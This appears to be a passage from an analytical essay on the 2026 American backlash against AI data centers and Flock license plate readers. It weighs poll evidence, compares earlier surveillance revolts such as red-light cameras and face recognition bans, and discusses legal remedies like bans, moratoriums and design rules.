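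In the same Milltown survey, only 8% of people who oppose data centers know of one near their home, a statistic that has been widely repeated. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Bove that people with no data center in their backyard now object because "what they oppose is AI". *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (Garimella, 2026) similarly concludes that people object whether or not they live near a data center, so this isn't the usual "not in my backyard" opposition.

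That conclusion doesn't follow, because most of these polls ask people to imagine a data center in their own area. Someone who lives a hundred miles from the nearest site may oppose one nearby without objecting to the distant one. A better test is to ask the same people about different locations. Lundry reports that Stockton University did this with New Jersey voters. They split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. The 25-point difference between national and local opposition looks like ordinary reluctance to have one nearby. The 40% who oppose data centers nationally have some broader objection, which could be to AI or to the water and electricity the centers use.

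Milltown's other results suggest less public hostility, with 38% supporting a data center near their home and 34% opposing one. Milltown advises leading AI labs, and its numbers differ widely from those of Heatmap, Gallup and Annenberg. Even in this survey, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed one. Many people apparently would accept a data center but want officials to settle the terms first.

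### Somewhere to say no

Garimella attributes the backlash to residents' leverage over tech companies. For twenty years, these companies changed people's lives without needing their permission. Now they need land, zoning changes and permits, and residents have some control over all three. The political scientist Dave Karpf, who opposes the industry, makes the same argument. He wouldn't rank data centers' energy use among the ten biggest worries about AI, but Congress rarely acts, and a zoning board might. He compares this to people who use copyright claims to get abusive images of themselves removed from websites, because platforms enforce copyright even though it isn't the real complaint.

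This raises a problem for Masley, because people who use zoning as a tool may not give their real reasons. A resident who fears AI would be wise to talk about noise at a hearing, since the board can act on noise. But she has no reason to hide her views in an anonymous survey, and survey respondents also talk about water and electricity, so most of them are probably sincere. Public First (2026) found that when people had to choose between considerations, they focused on resources and costs, especially if they were inclined to oppose data centers.

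Garimella takes the opposite view, arguing that the anger must have another cause because the evidence for higher electricity bills is weak. But people can sincerely worry about something that isn't true. Garimella's data also ends in 2024, and the evidence for higher bills has become stronger since then.

Leverage explains people's actions better than their opinions. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) matched 2,191 projects with 603 local restrictions. Local governments were most likely to adopt a restriction in the first six months after a project was announced, and those early restrictions were also the most likely to stop the project. Speed may not be the only reason, since places that act quickly may also have angrier residents or weaker projects. Still, the result fits the idea that people fight hardest while a decision is open. Leverage can't explain the swing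 in the Heatmap polls, because councils had the same power over zoning in August 2025 as they did the following spring.

### Plate readers as a test

The essay treats the two revolts as one movement, so a common explanation also has to account for opposition to Flock, and household costs don't. The Flock extension that Denver's council rejected in 2025 would have cost $666,000, or less than a dollar per resident. No one expects license plate cameras to raise electric bills or dry up wells. If Lundry is right about data centers, people who oppose the cameras must have a different reason.

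Masley applies this approach only to data centers, but it extends easily to plate readers. People may object to plate readers because of what they have learned about them, such as the searches for immigrants and the officers who tracked their ex-wives. If so, the two revolts could be reactions to separate problems, even though they happened at about the same time.

The two revolts do share some conditions that make opposition easier. Reporters can write a local story about the cameras in almost any town, using that town's search logs. The parties hadn't told their voters what to think of Flock either, and Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders are among the senators who have proposed bills against it. A city council can also cancel a contract, just as it can refuse a rezoning. Caulfield and Garimella therefore explain why the revolts look alike better than they explain why people are angry.

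Populism is the only one of these explanations that attributes both revolts to the same motive. It fits much of what campaigners say, and resentment of powerful companies may well bring some of them to both kinds of meeting. But the people who oppose Flock at one council meeting could be very different from those who oppose a data center at another. To test this explanation, pollsters would have to ask the same respondents about both technologies and check whether distrust of tech companies predicts opposition to each, after accounting for privacy and environmental concerns.

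### Which of these compete with salience?

Several of these explanations address how data centers came to public attention. Caulfield explains why the news media covered them so heavily, Weinstein explains why they make such a memorable symbol, and Masley describes which claims people remembered. Selinger and Ramjee could accept most of this. The leverage explanation is also compatible with their view, since people who notice a harm still need a way to act on it.

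Some direct evidence suggests that attention grew while people's reasons stayed much the same. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that in March 2025, before opposition rose sharply, nearly a third of voters' substantive answers to an open-ended question about data centers mentioned energy demand. Voters also mentioned strain on the grid and water use. A year later, a much larger part of the public made the same complaints.

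Masley instead disagrees with the essay about whether the harms people noticed were real. Selinger and Ramjee write as though attention reveals harms that people had overlooked. If Masley is even partly right, attention also spread false claims of harm, like the 267% increase in bills. A revolt that begins this way can still be justified for other reasons, but it shows only that people will fight a technology they believe is hurting them. That is less encouraging than the idea that people will recognize a technology's real harms once they look closely.

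The strongest rival to the salience explanation is a simpler one, that the harms grew. If data centers raised electricity bills, people may have objected to the higher bills without watching data centers any more closely than before. Regional differences in Gallup's March survey suggest that this explains only part of the opposition. PJM's grid doesn't reach the West, so people there didn't bear its higher costs, yet 63% of them opposed a local data center. Opposition was 76% in the Midwest and 75% in the South, and PJM serves parts of both. The comparison is rough because Western states have had their own price increases, but if PJM's costs caused most of the opposition, the gap between regions should have been much wider.

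### How many opponents mention surveillance?

According to the essay's title, Americans shrugged off surveillance until Flock and data centers came along. If that is true of data centers, at least a fair number of their opponents should object to surveillance. None of the surveys below reports the percentage who do, but together they show that it must be small.

| Source | How people gave their reasons | What came out on top | Surveillance or privacy |
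|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April 2026 | In their own words | Use of resources (50%) | Not among the reasons Gallup describes |
| National Security Institute, June 2026 | In their own words | Water, resources, environment | Not among the most common words |
| Koyama and colleagues, to January 2026 | In Reddit posts | Use of resources (43%), siting and secrecy (34%) | None of the four themes |
| Verasight, May 2026 | From a checklist | Energy or water prices (59%) | Not on the list |
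| ARI, July 2026 | By rating each concern | Bills, subsidies and deals without public input (77% each) | Not on the list |

The two checklists don't show whether people were worried about surveillance, because it wasn't an option. The pollsters may have left it out because they didn't expect many people to choose it, but they could have been wrong. The open-ended answers are much better evidence, since anyone worried about surveillance could say so.

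Gallup's results put a rough upper limit on the share of data center opponents who named surveillance as a reason. Someone who opposed data centers because they help companies or police watch people would most naturally fall under "specific AI concerns", a category that Masley puts at 13% of opponents. That category must also include people worried about jobs, misinformation and other AI issues, so even if surveillance were a leading concern within it, the share would probably be a few percent of all opponents. Some such answers may have been placed in another category, but Gallup doesn't mention surveillance or privacy in its description of why people object.

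The Reddit study supports the same conclusion, though its method has a weakness. Koyama and colleagues used a language model to sort the posts, then grouped the 243 that opposed data centers by the reasons the model had identified. The smallest of the four groups contained 20 posts, about 8%, so a surveillance theme of that size would probably have formed its own group. But the researchers told the model to count a post as opposed if it raised concerns about resources, money or health, and their rules didn't mention privacy. The model may therefore have included some posts about surveillance in the 456 it classified as taking no position.

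Some people do connect data centers with surveillance. According to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026), Sharmin Hossain told a reporter at a Philadelphia rally in August 2026 that tech companies were expanding their computing services "to expand their surveillance", and she also objected to Flock cameras. Hossain fits the essay's explanation of the backlash, but the surveys suggest that she is unusual in making this connection.

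Americans do worry about privacy. Annenberg asked about the effects of AI in 13 areas, and personal privacy and data security did worst, with 69% expecting a negative effect and 6% a positive one. Yet few of the people who expect harm named privacy as a reason to keep a data center out of their town, presumably because blocking the building would do little to protect their data but would keep the noise and water use away.

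The shift against data centers is the best-documented change of attitude in either backlash, because the same pollster asked the same kind of question a year apart. But it reflects how people feel about large industrial buildings and the companies behind them. It can't show that Americans stopped accepting surveillance, because so few of the people who changed their minds were thinking about surveillance. That part of the essay's argument depends on the opposition to Flock alone, for which there is much less before-and-after evidence.

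Selinger and Ramjee could instead appeal to autonomy, and the opposition to data centers offers some evidence for this. A third of the opposing Reddit posts concerned siting and secrecy, and in the OpenAI-funded survey, 28% of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% said the data centers themselves had. People evidently resent having others decide for them. But they have also resented it with highways, landfills and power plants, and nobody took those fights as a sign that Americans were about to reject surveillance.

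## Whether the resistance extends to other surveillance

If Americans have stopped accepting surveillance, we would expect them to object also to kinds that are harder to notice than a camera on a pole. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, compares Flock's roughly 120,000 cameras with a 2019 forecast that the country would have more than 85 million surveillance cameras by 2021. On those figures, Flock has about one camera in 700, which leaves a lot of other surveillance for people to oppose. The ratio understates Flock's importance, though, because many of the other cameras are in shops and lobbies and don't feed a shared database.

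### Replacing the vendor

A city that drops Flock can buy plate readers from other companies. Axon, best known for Tasers and police body cameras, began selling fixed plate readers in 2025. Motorola Solutions has sold them since it bought Vigilant in 2019. Fresno is keeping its readers but changing vendors. DeFlock The USA's *Flock Layoffs, Axon’s Growth* (2026) describes Axon as still expanding while Flock cuts staff, though it offers no figures. A count of canceled Flock contracts therefore includes both cities that gave up plate readers and cities that switched vendors.

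Whether switching vendors helps depends on what residents objected to. If the new vendor installs as many cameras and keeps the data for 30 days, local police can still look up 480 records of a driver who passes 16 cameras a day, so the switch doesn't help a resident who didn't want police to record her movements at all. A resident who was angry about outside searches might reasonably accept the switch for now, because an officer in another state who searches Flock's network will no longer find her car. That protection may be partial, and it could shrink as more cities move to the same vendor, since each one makes the vendor's network more useful to share.

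*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build or use AI systems. The outcomes depended partly on whether the institution had a workable alternative to the disputed system. A council can drop Flock more easily when another company can supply plate readers, but dropping Flock then does less to reduce surveillance.

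Councils also have no control over some license plate data. Digital Recognition Network, a Motorola subsidiary, collects plate sightings from cameras on private vehicles, including those of repossession agents, and sells access to the data.

### Doorbells and glasses

Ring's break with Flock looks like the clearest case of the resistance spreading to another company. The two had announced in October 2025 that police using Flock's software would be able to ask Ring owners for video. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Ring advertised a feature that searches neighbors' camera footage for a lost dog. Many viewers saw that the same method could find a person. Within days the companies called off their plan, saying it would take more time and resources than they had expected.

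This was a quick but narrow win for public anger. Ring gave up a link with Flock that had not yet launched. It kept the dog search and an arrangement with Axon, similar to the Flock one, that lets police request footage. Pi and colleagues list strategic concession among the ways institutions respond to a challenge, and Ring's retreat fits that description whatever its motive.

People also kept using doorbell cameras. The Texas Public Policy Foundation says 10 million Americans have installed one and that these cameras "come courtesy of the free market." A Ring owner chose the camera and can take it down, so one who objects to Flock isn't necessarily inconsistent.

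People wearing camera glasses can film others wherever they go, without consent. Merchant writes that Americans "overwhelmingly despise" Meta's newest AI glasses, which critics have nicknamed "pervert glasses". Yet EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, reported selling more than 7 million pairs worldwide in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2023 and 2024 together. A product can succeed with a small minority of buyers even if most people dislike being around it. Those sales came before the anger of summer 2026, so they can't show whether it hurt the product. They do show that dislike among bystanders doesn't limit sales in the way that dislike among voters can end a police contract, since bystanders have no vote on other people's glasses.

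### Faces and phones

Face recognition expanded in 2025, but organized local resistance to it was far smaller than resistance to Flock cameras. Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave agents a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that tries to identify a person from a photograph taken on the street. The Washington Post found that New Orleans police had for about two years received live alerts from a private camera network that matched passing faces against a watch list. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025. Civil liberties groups criticized both programs, but nothing on the scale of the Flock cancellations followed. The federal app involves no local contract that residents could oppose.

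Phone location data is even less visible. Apps collect the coordinates, and brokers buy them, combine them, and sell them to customers that include federal agencies. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

States have done more. In 2025 Montana barred its government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to get, and Oregon banned the sale of precise location data. A Maryland privacy law that took effect the same year also bans such sales. These laws don't bind federal agencies in the way a federal statute would, but the sales bans reduce what brokers can sell.

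These laws passed without pressure from crowds like those at the Flock meetings, which fits poorly with the salience explanation, at least as a guide to where limits come from. The least visible surveillance in this group got some of the firmest rules, while camera glasses, which many people could see and mock, got none. Legislators can act on an issue few voters are thinking about if advocates persuade them and opposition is weak, so the extent of public anger is not a reliable measure of the extent of legal protection.

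Across these cases, the public resisted most where a company had to please a mass audience or a council had to approve a contract, as the leverage explanation predicts. If people had come to reject surveillance in general, there should have been more resistance to face recognition and location tracking, even if it failed. The relative lack of resistance doesn't prove that people accept these technologies, because they may not know about them or may see nothing they can do.

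### What earlier revolts left behind

Americans have turned against surveillance before, and the results vary a great deal:

| Revolt | How long it lasted | What remained | What it didn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Data Bank | About three years from 1965 | A dead proposal, then a privacy statute in 1974 | Separate government databases |
| Red-light cameras | Roughly a decade; Houston voted in 2010 | Local and state bans, including Texas's in 2019 | Speed cameras and plate readers |
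| Google Glass | Less than two years from 2013 | No law | Later camera glasses |
| Police face recognition | Bans began in 2019; some loosened by 2022 | Some city bans | Federal use and help from other police departments |

The National Data Bank was a plan from Lyndon Johnson's presidency to combine records from different federal agencies in one computer center. Its supporters wanted better statistics. Opponents in Congress and the press feared it could lead to a file on every citizen, and the government dropped the plan. That alone would have had little lasting effect, because agencies kept building their own computer systems. The more durable result was the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after further debate over government records and the Watergate scandal. It limits how agencies may share their records on a person.

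Half a century later, in March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data with one another. Unions and advocacy groups used the Privacy Act to sue over access to federal records. They didn't win every case, but the law gave them legal grounds to challenge that access long after the public had forgotten the data bank.

Canceling a program's budget is weaker protection. In 2003, Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon program to search many kinds of records for signs of terrorism, but did not outlaw such searches. Other agencies took over parts of the research.

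Red-light cameras provoked a longer fight. Houston voters rejected theirs in 2010, and the number of American communities using them fell from a peak of about 540 in 2012 to fewer than 400 by 2024. Drivers hated the fines at least as much as the photographs, so the opposition was only partly about surveillance. Meanwhile, cities kept adopting speed cameras. Li, Malagavalli and colleagues (2026) report in *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* that 247 communities had speed camera programs in July 2024. They also cite New York City's finding that speeding had fallen by an average of 73% at fixed cameras in school zones, and results like that help camera programs survive.

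Texas banned red-light cameras in 2019, but the law did not cover cameras that photograph everyone who drives past, and Texas towns then installed Flock's. A law that bans only one kind of device can stay in force after public attention fades without restricting newer kinds.

Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015 but kept selling a workplace version until 2023. By 2025, millions of people had bought better-looking smart glasses from another company, as EssilorLuxottica's sales show.

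In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its agencies from using face recognition. Somerville, Oakland and others followed. Within a few years, some governments loosened their rules. New Orleans, which had adopted a ban in December 2020, let police use the technology again in 2022 for certain serious crimes. Virginia replaced its tight 2021 restrictions with rules that permit it. People had grown more worried about crime by then, and crime was probably more on voters' minds than a technology the police weren't using.

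San Francisco's 2019 ordinance banned face recognition and required the Board of Supervisors to approve policies for other surveillance tools. In March 2024, voters passed Proposition E with about 54% of the vote. It weakened the approval requirement by letting police try a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it. This shows that the public mood can reverse, even in a city that had led the country in restricting surveillance. It also gives some reason to doubt that the Flock votes of 2026 will settle the matter in those towns.

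Police can also get around a local ban on face searches while it remains in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked neighboring departments to run face searches for them. Town limits restrict face searches less than data centers, because a blocked data center has to be built somewhere else, while police can still get the results of a search run by another department.

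### The dispute over endurance

Two writers who published within a day of each other in August disagree about whether the anger of 2026 will last. Merchant described "a genuine, sustained demonstration of rage" at some of the tech industry's main aims, and considered it far more serious than the "techlash" over disinformation on social media during Trump's first term. He wrote that AI companies responded to protests in the spring with some contrition but changed little, and that opposition kept spreading. On this view, the anger should last because the problems that caused it remain.

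Andrew Sharp, a writer connected with the newsletter Stratechery, expected opposition to data centers to fade. *Is Data Centre Criticism Sustainable?* (Heer, 2026) quotes his argument that movements driven by social media often lose momentum as quickly as they gain it, with examples including calls to defund the police and the display of Ukrainian flags. His closest parallel is fracking, which people once feared would ruin their water. Sharp writes that companies went ahead anyway and "the critics mostly forgot about it."

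Heer replies that people stopped talking about these things without necessarily changing their minds. Gallup found lower confidence in the police in July 2026 than in June 2020. In a spring 2025 Pew survey, 51% of Americans opposed more fracking and 45% supported it, with support up only 8 points from its low in 2020. So although fracking has been a success for the industry, it is a poor example of the public coming to like something.

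Sharp can still be right about the politics. If opposition stays at 51% but nobody organizes around it, drilling continues, and a company has little reason to care about the polls. Heer accepts that fury over data centers could fade this way, because construction may go ahead regardless. In Louisiana, for instance, state regulators overturned a judge's order to disclose the job projections and electricity needs of a huge Meta data center. People who give up after that are resigned, but an observer who sees only their silence might conclude that they now approve.

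The two forecasts also cover different lengths of time. Merchant had evidence of many months of anger, while Sharp was thinking about years. The events of autumn 2026 support Merchant so far, but they can't yet refute Sharp. The 43 cases studied by Pi and colleagues give a reason to take the longer view, because wins were often partial or reversible. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat the implementation of a promised change as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. They chose prominent, well-documented disputes, so their cases don't show how often wins are later lost. But if even prominent campaigns struggle to secure lasting change, a small town's campaign against a camera contract may well struggle too.

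### Did opposition ease in October?

On 28 October, six days before the elections, *Is America Getting Over Its Data Center Panic?* (Bolt, 2026) reported that opposition to data centers had eased and support had grown. The headline called this "the first crack in the backlash". If the finding held up, it would suggest that Sharp's forecast was already coming true.

Other polls from that month suggest the opposite. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that 50% of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January and the highest figure since Politico began polling on the subject. A CNBC poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), found 63% against a nearby AI data center and 13% in favor.

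It is easy to produce a decline by comparing the wrong polls. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) covers a survey from the end of August, and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* appeared on 23 November. Set in order with the others, they look like a falling trend:

| When (2026) | Poll | Opposed | Location asked about |
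|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Embold Research for Heatmap | 75% | Near their home |
| Late August | YouGov | Nearly two-thirds | In their community |
| October | CNBC | 63% | Nearby |
| October | Politico | 50% | Within three miles |
| November | Rasmussen Reports | 57% | Local |

But these results come from different pollsters asking different questions, and the two from October are 13 points apart. Polls that repeat the same questions are much better evidence of change, and several of those, including Politico's, show opposition rising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 12-point increase between late winter and summer. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports a similar shift in Pew Research Center polling since January, although many people were still unsure about the subject or unfamiliar with it.

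Even a pollster's comparison with its own earlier survey can mislead. In a poll of 1,000 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way from random sampling alone. The margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4.4 points, so a 3-point drop could appear even if opinion had not changed. A single poll that departs from the rest needs a second one to confirm it.

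The side favoring restriction won all but one of the local contests in November, so the votes don't suggest a sudden drop in opposition. Opposition could still have eased by a few points nationally, since a change that small would hardly have shown in towns where opponents had organized and the restrictions passed with 70% or 80% of the vote.

A better reason to expect some easing is that many opponents seem open to a deal. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums weakens if companies commit to paying the electricity costs and reducing the local environmental impact. Trump similarly wrote in October that unpopular data centers become popular "when a financial deal is struck", and urged developers to pay communities a "dividend". A poll that mentions such terms could show less opposition than one that doesn't,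 even if nobody has changed their mind.

The end of the campaign will also test how much of the opposition depended on attention. Politico counted 579 advertisements mentioning data centers in competitive races for Congress and governor, virtually all negative and almost 80% from Democrats. Those advertisements have stopped. Judging by Rasmussen's 57%, most voters appear to have still been opposed three weeks later, but it will take much longer to tell whether they remain opposed.

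Partisanship could prolong the opposition among Democrats and weaken it among Republicans. In the CNBC poll, 80% of Democrats opposed a nearby data center and only 4% supported one. Among Trump's MAGA supporters, 40% were opposed and 29% were in favor. If data centers become a Republican cause, Democrats may remain opposed out of party loyalty long after the subject has left the news, while Republicans drift toward their party's position. The opposition would then last, but without the cross-party support that made it unusual in 2026.

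### Making a limit last

*Privacy Nicks* starts from the assumption that attention will fade, and proposes three kinds of remedy that don't depend on it.

Protecting people collectively means judging surveillance by its effect on everyone, rather than mostly by its effect on one person, as happens under current law. Suppose a camera network does a dollar's worth of harm to each of a million drivers. None of them has a reason to sue, though the total harm is a million dollars. Courts that recognized harm to a group could consider all of it at once. Hartzog and colleagues adopt legal scholar Nancy Kim's idea that when comparable interests in autonomy conflict, the interest shared by everyone should prevail. This helps with Ring and camera glasses, where one person's consent exposes many others. It is less clear how a judge would decide that two interests are comparable, and supporters of the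 cameras can also claim a shared interest in safety.

Design rules apply to a device or software before anyone uses it. According to the article, most privacy law limits what people may do with a tool but doesn't cover how the tool's design makes those things easy. The article suggests holding companies liable for dangerous designs, much as product liability law does for defective goods, and requiring protective default settings. For plate readers, a design rule could require software to check each plate against the hot list and delete it within minutes if it doesn't match, as New Hampshire law requires police to do. If the system never kept the records, an officer couldn't look up his ex-wife's movements, even when no one was reading the audit logs, but detectives couldn't search the records either.

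Courts can also block such rules. The article cites as one example a California law requiring online services to build in strong privacy protections for children, but a federal judge blocked it in 2023 and again in 2025.

Hartzog and colleagues mainly argue for outright bans. They argue that procedures such as warrants and consent forms end up justifying surveillance, because agencies that follow them may continue it and the public gets used to it. A ban holds "no matter how acclimated people become to being watched". They concede that bans are inflexible and politically difficult. Their examples include the federal wiretap law's prohibition, in force since 1968, on making or selling devices meant mainly for secret eavesdropping.

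The record since 2019 suggests that bans deserve less confidence, and procedures perhaps less criticism, than they have received. New Orleans undid its ban in under two years, but the council had to propose the change and vote for it, which gave opponents a chance to fight. A moratorium can end without a vote. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, and New York's one-year halt on large data centers will also expire unless the state extends it. This difference matters a great deal once the public has stopped paying attention, because supporters of surveillance have to act to repeal a ban but can just wait for a moratorium to expire.

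The reach of a surveillance law also depends on how lawmakers define the practice. In December 2025, Ring introduced a feature that recognizes the faces of people who come to the door. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Ring didn't offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of their laws on biometric data. Illinois passed its law in 2008 and Texas in 2009, before Ring existed. Both laws still applied, without new public opposition, because they restrict the collection of face data by any device. Texas's ban on red-light cameras, by contrast, did nothing to stop Flock.
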